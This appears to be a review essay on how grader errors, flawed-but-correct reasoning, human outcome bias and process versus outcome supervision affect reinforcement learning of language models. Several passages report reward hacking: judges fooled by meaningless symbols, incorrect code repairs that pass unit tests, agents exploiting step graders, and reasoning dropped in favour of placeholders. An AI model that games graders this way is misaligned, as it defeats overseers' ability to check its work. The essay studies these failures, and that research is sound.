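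Wrong reference answers can do more harm than randomly flipped grades, even when the model can't exploit them. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Zhu and Kang replaced correct answers with a model's own mistakes. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Unlike random flips, these errors consistently reward mistakes the model is already likely to make.

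### How often graders are wrong

Graders differ in which mistake they make more often. Gupta and Joshi collected these error rates, from which $J$ follows:

| Grader | Good rejected | Bad accepted | $J$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based answer checker, MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge, MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematics answers | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |
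| Weak language-model judge, medical criteria | 6.8% | 10.3% | 0.83 |

When answer checkers make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers written in unexpected formats. Rule-based checkers accept 86–93% of correct answers on average in mathematics, but only 35–58% in general science. Acceptance rates also depend on a checker's settings. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

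Unit tests more often err by accepting bad work. A program that searched for loopholes found an incorrect repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to repair real software. Adding tests doesn't reliably solve the problem. When language models wrote new tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of those tests rejected the correct repair.

Language-model judges usually lean towards accepting answers, and some are easy to fool. Llama-3-70B accepted an average of 80.6% of responses that had only meaningless symbols or generic openings in place of answers, while OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0%. These rates come from deliberate attacks, so they show what an agent could exploit during training, but they don't measure how often a judge errs on ordinary answers.

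A grader's error rates can also change as the agent improves, because the agent's remaining mistakes become harder to spot. One language-model grader that worked without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. Even if it accepted every correct answer from the strong models, its $J$ for them would be only 0.17. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

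Those figures come from comparing different models outside training, but a study of medical answers found a similar change during training. A weak judge checked each answer against a list of criteria. Among the criteria it newly marked as satisfied, the share it got wrong rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the agent's own attempts at the start and end of training, because a test on a fixed set of answers can miss such a change.

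## Do agents scored only on answers learn sound reasoning?

A flawed success is an attempt that reaches the right result through wrong reasoning. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. The same trick turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. But the grader correctly gives the answer 1/4 a score of 1, so training reinforces the faulty reasoning. The opposite case is a good booking that fails because of an outage.

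### How common flawed successes are

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, had three models solve problems from a mathematics training set, then used another model, Qwen3-32B, to check the reasoning behind every right answer. It flagged 20–40% of these solutions as flawed. (Xie and colleagues' figure of 18.2% was a share of steps, and one wrong step makes a whole solution flawed.) On a separate benchmark, 85% of the solutions Qwen3-32B flagged were flawed, and it caught 91% of the flawed ones. The false alarms and missed flaws nearly cancel, so the 20–40% range is probably about right if Qwen3-32B was equally accurate on the training problems.

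Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 problems, rewarding only right answers, and then tested it on AIME 2024. They scored it with ordinary pass@k and with a stricter version that also requires another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge the reasoning sound. They report a gap of 31.2 points between the two scores. The ordinary score kept rising with more tries, while the stricter one began to level off at around 64 tries and was only 26.7% at 1,024.

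Repeated guessing can explain part of such a gap. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guesser has a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries, and a 23% chance in 256. Guessing can therefore also raise Zhu and colleagues' AIME scores, which allow 256 tries. In an extreme case, *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) examined 239 right answers by small models to AIME problems that at least one of the four models in the comparison had failed in all 4,096 tries. The reasoning behind 231 of those answers was wrong.

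Not every flaw is serious. Mang and colleagues' annotators sorted 131 flaws into six types. The most common type, with 34 flaws, was skipping a precondition, such as dividing by $x$ without checking that $x$ isn't zero. Another 15 were errors that didn't affect the answer. But 22 were numerical coincidences like the crossed-out sixes, and 21 were "miracle steps", in which the right result appears suddenly after a series of invalid steps.

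To find out where the miracle steps came from, Mang and colleagues had the model give its 64 most likely answers to each problem without reasoning. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. The model may have memorised some of these answers in pre-training, though the experiment shows only a correlation.

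Stronger models less often reach right answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues collected 32 problems on which their own model had reached right answers only through flawed reasoning. On these problems, 12 of o4-mini's 25 right answers had flawed reasoning, compared with 4 of GPT-5's 29. The problems were chosen to provoke flawed successes, so the rates on ordinary problems should be lower. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) also finds a smaller gap between right answers and right reasoning in the best and largest models.

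### Helpful early, harmful later

Ding and colleagues argue that flawed successes, meaning correct answers reached through unsound reasoning, help a model at first and hold it back later. When the model can't yet solve a problem properly, a flawed success gives it something to learn from in a group of attempts. Once it can, rewarding flawed successes takes credit away from sound ones.

Ding and colleagues grouped problems by how often a model solved them, as a stand-in for the stages of training. Right answers reached through flawed reasoning were most common on problems the model rarely solved and much rarer on those it usually solved. But in a real training run, the flawed share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's right answers stayed at around 30% as the model improved. When the researchers scored these flawed successes as failures, the model improved more slowly at first but ended with a higher score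 on AIME 2024.

Their method, FAPO, tries to get both benefits. A sound success scores 1, a flawed one 0 and a wrong answer −1. The group average then decides whether a flawed success counts as good or bad. These are the advantages before GRPO divides by the standard deviation:

| Group of eight | Average score | Sound | Flawed | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | −0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
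| 5 sound, 2 flawed, 1 wrong | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Training therefore encourages right answers with flawed reasoning while wrong answers outnumber soundly reasoned ones, and discourages them after that. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, this approach raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 38.9% to 42.4% and cut the share of right answers with flawed reasoning from 15.5% to 7.1%.

A further test on the 7-billion-parameter model gives clearer evidence that rewarding flawed successes does harm than that it helps. The model scored 32.1 when a flawed success earned the full reward of 1, and 34.6, 36.8 and 39.6 when it earned 1/3, 0 and −1/3. Even the lowest of these rewards was higher than the −1 for a wrong answer.

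Mang and colleagues replaced the answer score with a grade from 0 to 10 for the whole solution, based on a list of criteria for that problem. The stricter pass@1024 on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, and miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Gemini both wrote the criteria and judged the final results, which could have favoured this method, but a manual check found no such bias.

### Why sound reasoning usually gains

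The case for scoring only answers is that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, so on average it collects more reward. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proved this for GRPO with large groups. Let $p$ be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that a sound attempt gets the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that an unsound one does. The average advantages are

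$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A\mid\text{sound}]=\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat A\mid\text{unsound}]=\frac{-p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. In effect, the answer check is an error-prone grader of reasoning. Flawed successes are its false positives, and $\alpha-\beta$ is its $J$. As long as that is positive, training makes sound reasoning more common.

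Wen and colleagues tested this by comparing Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO. On ordinary pass@k, which checks only final answers, the original model catches up if both get enough tries. When the researchers also required sound reasoning, as judged by an 8-billion-parameter model, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of tries up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on two easier problem sets, and it had none on a set with many physics questions.

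The theorem can hold even though the flawed share of successes stayed at 30% in Ding and colleagues' run, because it compares sound attempts with all unsound ones, most of which may get the wrong answer. It doesn't compare them with flawed successes alone, which receive the same reward. Suppose a model answers 20% of problems correctly and 30% of those successes are flawed. Then 14% of its attempts are sound successes and 6% are flawed ones. If training raises accuracy to 80% and the flawed share stays the same, both kinds of success become four times as common, at 56% and 24% of attempts.

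Training can still favor sound reasoning over flawed reasoning that sometimes reaches the right answer, if the sound reasoning works on more problems. For example, crossing out the shared digit correctly simplifies 16/64 but not 13/39, while dividing both numbers by a common factor works for both fractions. In Wen and colleagues' training run, the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose slowly. After 180 steps, nearly every answer to the easier training problems was right, but a substantial fraction still came from flawed reasoning.

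A model can also become more accurate without getting better at recognising mistakes. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training on answers. They planted arithmetic errors in its solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well at every stage, while the model's accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Because that gain was small, training may not have changed the model enough for the classifiers to show a difference.

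### When the answer is easy to guess

The size of $\beta$ depends largely on the task. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) treats the chance of getting a multiple-choice question right by flawed reasoning as a mixture of guessing and bias:

$$\beta=\frac gn+(1-g)\,s$$

Here $n$ is the number of options, $g$ the weight on random guessing, and $s$ the model's tendency to prefer the right option for some other reason. The table shows the effect of pure guessing ($g=1$) if 30% of attempts are sound and sound attempts succeed 90% of the time:

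| Possible answers | Unsound attempts that succeed | $J$ | Flawed share of successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 0.40 | 56% |
| 4 | 25% | 0.65 | 39% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.80 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.3% |

Ding and colleagues' results support this. After ordinary training, 45.7% of their larger model's right answers on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, had flawed reasoning, compared with 15.5% and 10.9% on two years of AIME. FAPO lowered the GPQA figure only to 42.0%. But the AIME figures are far above the 0.3% that blind guessing would produce, so the model must be using memory or partly correct reasoning to narrow down the answers.

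Long problems are also harder to solve by guessing if every step affects the answer. A model that guesses five steps, each with four possibilities, gets them all right about once in a thousand attempts. But if the final answer is only yes or no, the model can get the steps wrong and still be right half the time.

Some right answers come from a guess at the end. Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, cut attempts off after 90% of the reasoning and had the model finish them again. For short, correct attempts at hard problems, only about 74% of the new endings were right. They then trained models on the average score of eight new endings instead of the original score. One NVIDIA model reached 95.4% on AIME 2026, compared with 91.5% under GRPO, or about one more problem in 30. The method roughly doubles the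 computation needed to generate attempts. It makes scores depend much less on lucky last-minute guesses, but flawed reasoning that reliably leads to the right answer still gets a full score.

Reliable shortcuts are the more serious problem. If picking the longest option gives the right answer 95% of the time and sound reasoning does so only 90% of the time, $J$ is −0.05, and training makes sound reasoning rarer, as it would with an exploitable grader. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this exception, noting that training would reinforce a bias left over from pre-training if it happened to give right answers.

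### Reasoning that the model doesn't use

A model with a good enough shortcut may stop using its written reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, looked for this with two measures. The first, *causal importance*, is about whether the answer depends on the reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each token and see how likely the model's final answer already is:

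$$\text{CIR}=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of the final answer after the first $k$ of $T$ tokens, and JS measures how far apart two probabilities are. A score near 0 means the model had settled on its answer before it began to reason.

The second measure, *sufficiency*, is whether someone could recover the answer from the reasoning alone. Yu and colleagues remove the answer from the text and give the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if that model reaches the same answer both times. Neither measure checks whether the reasoning is valid, so crossing out the sixes could do well on both.

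One study trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks, including puzzles, geometry and operations on grids of numbers, and rewarded only its answers. The reasoning's causal importance to the answer fell in 19 tasks, and its sufficiency for reaching the answer fell in 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy gained more than 50 percentage points. That isn't a fixed threshold, since both also rose on hard mathematics problems where accuracy went from 11% to 56%. Sufficiency held up better in a 7-billion-parameter model. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's entire reasoning on one type of logic puzzle became "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

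Many of these tasks didn't require written reasoning. When Yu and colleagues trained the model to answer directly, it did about as well on the tasks where both measures had ended up low. On the other tasks, reasoning raised accuracy by about 18 points. Dropping unused reasoning may therefore not reduce accuracy, but people can no longer check an answer by reading how the model reached it.

One of two remedies Yu and colleagues found is to train the model on a few worked examples before rewarding answers. They tested this on eight tasks where causal importance and sufficiency had both been close to zero, using explanations written by a stronger model, o3-mini. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. With enough examples, accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%.

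*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) supports this remedy in a different setting. A model trained on results alone to compare research ideas stopped writing reasoning partway through training. Models first trained on written reasoning kept producing coherent explanations under DAPO, but their explanations still became shorter under another variant of GRPO.

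The second remedy is to add one of the two measures to the reward. The rewarded measure rose, as expected, and the other generally rose too, while accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by repeating the question in its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also scored the text with any restatement of the question removed, and sufficiency still improved. The extra reward didn't reliably raise accuracy on tasks the model could hardly ever solve, because it gives no information about how to solve them.

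## How do people judge decisions once they know the result?

A person who grades an agent's attempt can read its reasoning and tool calls as well as its score. That person could approve a sensible booking that an outage ruined, or reject a right answer reached by wrongly crossing out the sixes in a fraction. But people judge a decision differently once they know its result, even when the result adds no information about the decision. Psychologists call this *outcome bias*.

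### The surgery case

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) described a 55-year-old man who had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The operation succeeded in one version of the story, and the man died in the other.

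Twenty undergraduates rated this and other medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The instructions reminded them to judge the quality of the thinking. They knew the same odds as the physician, so the result gave them no further reason to approve or disapprove.

| Decision | Rating after success | Rating after failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician chooses heart surgery | 0.85 | −0.05 |
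| Patient chooses heart surgery | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Physician chooses liver surgery | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Patient chooses liver surgery | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| Physician orders a worthless test | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| Physician picks one of two equally good tests; it indicates disease A | −0.07 | −1.30 |
| Physician picks one of two equally good tests; it indicates disease B | −0.22 | −1.35 |

The average gap between ratings of the successful and failed versions was 0.70 points. Students rated the success higher in 44% of the matched pairs, the failure higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. Each student saw both versions of every case, and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller.

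Outcome bias differs from *hindsight bias*, in which people who know what happened overestimate how likely it was beforehand. Baron and Hershey stated the odds to rule out hindsight bias. They suggest that when a patient dies in surgery, people focus on the argument against operating, and that this argument stays prominent when they try to imagine not knowing the result. In their experiments with monetary gambles, people also rated the thinking behind a choice as better when the rejected gamble turned out badly.

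Twenty students is a very small sample. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, and registered their plans in advance. Each person saw only one version. On average, people rated the physician's decision 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. They rated the patient's decision 1.76 after success and 0.90 after failure, a gap of 0.77 standard deviations. The original gaps were 0.53 and 0.21, but the sizes are hard to compare because the design changed.

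Participants in the replication also answered whether people should take the result into account. Only 44 said no, and even they rated the decision higher after success (1.71) than after failure (0.96). Most of the others thought the result should count. They may judge by results because they think it is right, so a reminder to be fair might not change their ratings.

A larger survey found the same pattern even when the decision that failed was the safer one. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) put the heart surgery case to 2,058 Americans. The successful operation carried an 8% risk of death and the failed one 2%, yet the average rating was 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure. When the same people answered again a few weeks later, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04.

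### Basketball coaches after close games

The participants had nothing at stake when they gave these ratings. Professional coaches have much more at stake, and in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (2015), the economists Lefgren, Platt and Price tested whether coaches make the same mistake. A team that wins by one point has played about as well as one that loses by one point. In more than 20,000 games of the NBA, the American professional basketball league, teams that won by one point and teams that lost by one point had nearly the same winning percentage over the five games before that result, and again over the five games after it.

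Coaches nevertheless changed their starting line-up after a third of narrow losses but only a quarter of narrow wins, according to *"Moral victories" might spare you from losing again*, an article from BYU, the economists' university. Price's own account, *The Blame Game* in Behavioral Scientist, gives a smaller difference, with coaches 17% more likely to change the line-up after a close loss. The economists estimate that the hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season.

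Coaches also reacted to pure luck. They can't control how well opponents shoot free throws, and betting markets can't predict it. When opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, the chance of a new starting line-up in the following game rose by roughly half a percentage point, a small effect where there should be none. In an earlier version of the study, on American football, Lefgren, Platt and Price found that coaches revised their attacking strategy even when the defence was to blame for the loss.

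*Replication* (2023) reports the same jump between narrow wins and narrow losses in the NBA, women's professional and college basketball, and the National Football League, though it has weakened over time in some cases. Coaches may change the line-up after a loss partly to show owners, who might fire them for losing, that they are doing something about it.

The coaches would have learned much more from the final margin than from the win or loss. Training on a score of 1 or 0 discards the same kind of information. A coach who drops a good line-up after an unlucky loss also stops collecting evidence about it, as in the hot stove effect.

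### Learning from one's own failures

The coaches drew too strong a lesson from a narrow failure, but other experiments suggest that people sometimes draw no lesson at all. *Not Learning From Failure* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2019) reports five studies of this with 1,674 participants. People guessed between two answers and then heard whether they were right or wrong. With only two options, either result revealed the correct answer.

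Chicago Booth's *Why Do We Say Less When a Black Child Goes Missing?*, which also covers this research, reports that telemarketers who had heard they were right answered 62% of questions correctly on a later test, against 48% for those who had heard they were wrong. In a task with symbols from an invented script, the figures were 80% and 59%. Participants learned as much from other people's failures as from other people's successes, so Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach concluded that people stop paying attention when they fail because failure hurts their self-esteem.

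Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021), in *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, repeated the symbol task with 520 people. The gap reappeared under the original conditions, at 1.23 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.71 in the other. It shrank to 0.26 when participants started with the full payment and lost money for each mistake, although the sums were identical. It shrank to 0.31 when the feedback also showed the correct answer. Neither of the smaller gaps was statistically significant, but only the first experiment showed clearly that changing the conditions made a difference.

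The symbol task may not measure learning properly, however. Suppose a participant guesses that symbol A means an animal, and the test then asks which symbol means an object. Someone who ignores the feedback and still thinks A is the animal will choose B, which is correct only if the first guess was right. *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* raises this objection and describes an experiment that reproduced the gap without giving participants any feedback.

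A short calculation shows how much this could explain. Let a share $L$ of each group learn the answer. Of the others, let a share $c$ stick to their first guess and the rest answer at random. The expected scores are

$$\text{after success: } L+(1-L)\,\frac{1+c}{2},\qquad \text{after failure: } L+(1-L)\,\frac{1-c}{2}$$

With $L=0.39$ and $c=0.34$, the scores are 80% and 59%, matching the published figures, even though both groups learn equally well. This explanation also fits the contrast with other people's failures, because an observer has no first guess to stick to.

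In *Reply to "A Tendency to Answer Consistently Can Generate Apparent Failures"*, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach accept that consistency explains the results of some experiments, but deny that it explains their original ones. They argue that the consistency explanation requires people to think they should follow their first intuition instead of new information. The 2019 studies also found that people remembered fewer of their own answers after failure, which is easier to explain by inattention than by consistency. The gap in scores is well replicated, but researchers still dispute its cause.

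### When the result is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey accept that results can sometimes be relevant to judging a decision. In their experiments, the judge knew everything the decision-maker knew, which rarely happens outside a laboratory. If a physician knew things about the patient that the judge doesn't, the result is a clue to what those things were. In a later paper (1992), Baron and Hershey examined when judging by results is justified.

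Suppose 80% of the patients surgeons operate on are suitable and have an 8% risk of dying, while the other 20% are unsuitable and have a 30% risk. By Bayes's theorem, a judge who knows only that a patient died should raise the probability that the patient was unsuitable from 20% to about 48%. If the patient survived, the judge should lower it to 16%. Once the judge learns that this patient's risk was 8%, the result gives no more information about whether the patient was suitable. In the experiments, people knew the risk but still changed their ratings based on the result.

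Results are also useful when the decision-maker has a reason to mislead the judge, and when the same decision will come up again. A player who draws cards from an unfamiliar deck learns something about how many are red, which a player with an ordinary deck already knows. Similarly, an airline that doesn't know how often its booking service fails can learn from a failed booking, even if the agent did nothing wrong.

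Baron and Hershey add that commissions of inquiry usually follow disasters, not policies that turned out well. This is reasonable when investigations are expensive, but developers who read only an agent's failed attempts will miss the attempts that succeeded despite bad decisions.

### Paying people for luck

Employers face the same problem when they can see what an employee achieved but not how hard the employee worked. In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), the economist Bengt Holmström worked out which information pay should depend on. Let $x$ be the result, $y$ some other signal, $a$ the employee's effort and $f(x,y\mid a)$ the probability of seeing that combination. The best pay $w(x,y)$ satisfies

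$$\frac{1}{u'(w(x,y))}=\lambda+\mu\,\frac{f_a(x,y\mid a)}{f(x,y\mid a)}$$

where $u'$ is the value the employee places on a little more money, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are constants. The fraction on the right measures how much more likely a little extra effort would have made that combination. Pay should depend on $y$ whenever $y$ changes this fraction for a given result. Economists call this the *informativeness principle*.

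An outage alone isn't evidence of whether a booking clerk was careful, but it changes how to interpret a failure. If careful and careless clerks both fail during an outage, a failure then is no evidence of carelessness and shouldn't lower the clerk's pay. The same failure on a day without an outage should count against the clerk. Ignoring outages when setting pay would make the clerk's income riskier without giving the clerk any more reason to be careful, and employers generally have to pay people extra to accept risk.

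Companies often ignore this advice when they pay their executives. In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (2001), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan looked at gains that chief executives couldn't have caused, such as an oil company's profits from a rise in the world oil price. Pay rose about as much for these lucky gains as for other gains. Companies with a large shareholder on the board rewarded luck less, which suggests that weak supervision is part of the cause. Pay may also rise with luck because rival companies would offer higher salaries in a boom, so a company has to pay more to keep its executive.

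### Accountable for the process or the result

Judging people by results can also change what they choose in the first place. Lewis and Simmons (2020), in *Prospective Outcome Bias*, found that people pay more to raise a high chance of success than a low one, because they expect to feel better about the cost if they win. They model the amount someone will pay as

$$(1-w)\,\Delta E+w\,E$$

where $\Delta E$ is the increase in the expected prize, $E$ is the expected prize afterwards, and $w$ is the weight on the likely result. For a $10 prize and a $w$ of 0.2, a person would pay $2.60 to go from an 80% to a 90% chance but only $1.20 to go from 10% to 20%. Each improvement is worth $1 on average.

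One remedy is to tell people that they will have to justify how they decided, whatever happens. Psychologists call this *process accountability*, and they call being judged on results *outcome accountability*. In an experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992), people who expected to be judged on how they decided put less additional money into a failing product than people who expected to be judged on the results. Early studies like this one generally favoured process accountability.

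A longer experiment with forecasters had the opposite result. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be judged on their accuracy, on following good methods, or on both. Those judged only on accuracy made better forecasts than those judged only on methods, and the gap grew over time. But those judged only on methods shared more useful knowledge. People judged on both forecast more accurately than the methods group and shared more useful knowledge than the accuracy group.

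The tournament suited outcome accountability because each person made many forecasts, so luck could average out, and forecasters could change their methods when the recommended ones stopped working. A surgeon judged on one operation or a manager judged on one product has neither advantage.

### Learning and blaming

People judging a decision may also ask how much blame someone deserves, which is a different question from how to do better next time. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams introduced the term *moral luck* in a pair of papers in 1976 for cases where blame depends on things outside a person's control. One of Nagel's examples is a truck driver who neglects to have the brakes checked. People blame the driver much more if a child runs into the road and is killed because the truck can't stop in time than if no child appears, even though the driver was equally careless in both cases.

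This conflicts with the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. Nagel thought the conflict was hard to resolve because luck also affects people's characters and the situations they face. If we excused everything that depends on luck, there might be nothing left to judge. Williams emphasised the driver's own feelings. He thought a driver who kills a child through no fault of their own will and should feel a kind of regret that a bystander doesn't.

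In both of Nagel's cases, the lesson for future driving is to have the brakes checked. The death may affect how much the driver is to blame, but it doesn't make that advice any better. Baron and Hershey therefore asked about the quality of thinking and avoided the word "responsible". They point out that punishing worse results more harshly can be sensible policy, because severity is a clue to negligence and a clear rule sets a precedent.

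A penalty in training changes how an agent behaves in future, so whether the agent deserves it is irrelevant. A human grader who marks down an unlucky booking because they think someone should be held responsible will make the agent less likely to repeat a good decision.

### Graders who know the result

If graders can see everything the agent knew when it acted, it is safest to hide the result from them. Telling them to ignore it probably won't be enough, because the people in Aiyer and colleagues' study who thought results shouldn't count were still influenced by them. For the same reason, human labels for an agent's individual steps could still reflect luck, even though they are meant to remove its effect.

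The grader often knows less than the agent did, and in those cases hiding the result discards useful evidence. A failed booking might reveal a baggage rule that both had overlooked. The grader could rate the decision first, then see the result and change the rating only if they can name a fact the agent could have known. For example, they could change it because the customer's profile listed a free suitcase, but not because the booking service went down.

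Replacing people with a language model may not remove the effect of knowing the result. Toubia and colleagues had a model answer the surgery question as each participant would, based on that person's other survey answers, and its ratings did not differ significantly between success and failure. But the simulated participants all approved of the operation, and they were far more willing than real people to accept a risky vaccine. The similar ratings may therefore reflect trust in medicine rather than an ability to ignore results.

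Developers can test their own graders with the method from the surgery experiments. They would remove the ending from the record of one attempt, then tell one group of graders that it succeeded and another that it failed. A third group should be told no result. Neither the original study nor the replication included such a group, and without one, nobody can tell whether being told of a success raises the ratings, being told of a failure lowers them, or both.

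## Does grading each step teach better lessons than grading the result?

Developers can train an agent on a grader's judgement of each step, which researchers call *process supervision*, or on results alone, which they call *outcome supervision*. Early experiments favoured grading the steps, but developers have since trained strong models on results alone.

### The first comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared feedback on each step with feedback on the result at DeepMind. They used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems whose answers are all whole numbers. In their outcome-based method, a 70-billion-parameter model attempted each training problem 96 times, then learned to imitate the solutions with the right answer. In their simplest process-based method, the model learned to imitate solutions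 written by people.

They also trained two *reward models*, which predict after each step whether a solution is on track. One learned from final answers, and the other from labels by people who marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions. The labelers could see a reference solution, so knowing the right answer may have influenced their labels. In the tests, each policy wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

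| Policy learned from | Answer chosen by | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own right answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

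The two kinds of training led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but training on answers alone led to far more correct answers with faulty steps. The figures for faulty steps are rough because the checkers often disagreed. The 12.4% figure would be 2.1% if both checkers had to find a fault, and 22.8% if one was enough.

The reward model trained on answers was surprisingly good at judging steps, and its predictions matched the human step labels more closely than the answer labels it had learned from. When Uesato and colleagues trained a policy on the solutions this model rated highest, the share of right answers with a faulty step fell to 5.5%, although the policy had seen only five human solutions. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same effect to train a step grader by rewarding it only for judging the final answer correctly.

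Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, tested which labels produce the best grader. They trained graders on identical sets of solutions, using a label for every step, one label for the whole solution, or a check of the final answer. A larger grader, rather than people, supplied the first two kinds of label. Each grader picked the solution it rated highest from 500 attempts at each problem. Step labels gave the best results at every size of training set, and final-answer checks gave the worst, partly because they count solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning as correct. *TextualVerifier* (2025) puts the accuracy of Lightman and colleagues' step-trained grader at 78.2% on the MATH test problems.

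That experiment measured how well a grader chooses among finished solutions. Training a policy against a grader is a much harder test, because the policy can also learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

### DeepSeek's choice

DeepSeek trained its R1 model without a reward model that grades each step. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), DeepSeek reasoned that checkable answers in mathematics and code probably provide enough information, and that step graders, like other learned reward models, can be exploited.

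Step rewards are also hard to design. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes attempts to divide reasoning by sentence, line and explicit markers. The researchers scored the pieces with a language-model judge, by matching intermediate values, and by measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these rewards helped at any of the three model sizes or on either dataset. Even the plausible ones were specific to one kind of task, such as linear algebra or logical inference.

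R1's success shows that a model can learn to reason well without step grades, but not how many fewer attempts it might have needed with them.

### How much the total hides

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, approached that question mathematically. In their set-up, every step has a true reward, and the score for the attempt is the sum of these rewards. Process supervision reveals each reward, while outcome supervision reveals only the total. A learner with a fixed collection of scored attempts can still search for step rewards that add up to the right totals:

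$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r}\sum_{(\tau,R)}\big(r(\tau)-R\big)^2$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the sum of the proposed rewards over attempt $\tau$, and $R$ is the score the attempt received. Jia and colleagues proved that, with high probability, using $\hat r$ to estimate a policy's average return gives an error of at most roughly

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of attempts, $|\mathcal R|$ the number of reward functions under consideration, and $\delta$ the chance that the guarantee fails. $C$ measures how well the data cover the policy's behaviour. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes an action in a given situation and how often the recorded attempts do.

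Step rewards can be wrong even when they add up to the correct total. For example, the learner could overrate the first step by 0.5 and underrate the last by 0.5. But different attempts reach the same situation by different routes and leave it by different routes, so for every total to be correct, the errors before that situation must cancel the errors after it in every combination. This is possible only if the error up to that point is nearly the same on every route, and an error of that kind does little harm.

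By this measure, learning from result scores is harder than learning from step rewards by at most a factor that grows as a power of the number of steps. That factor can be large. If attempts have ten times as many steps, keeping the same error bound may require a thousand times as much data.

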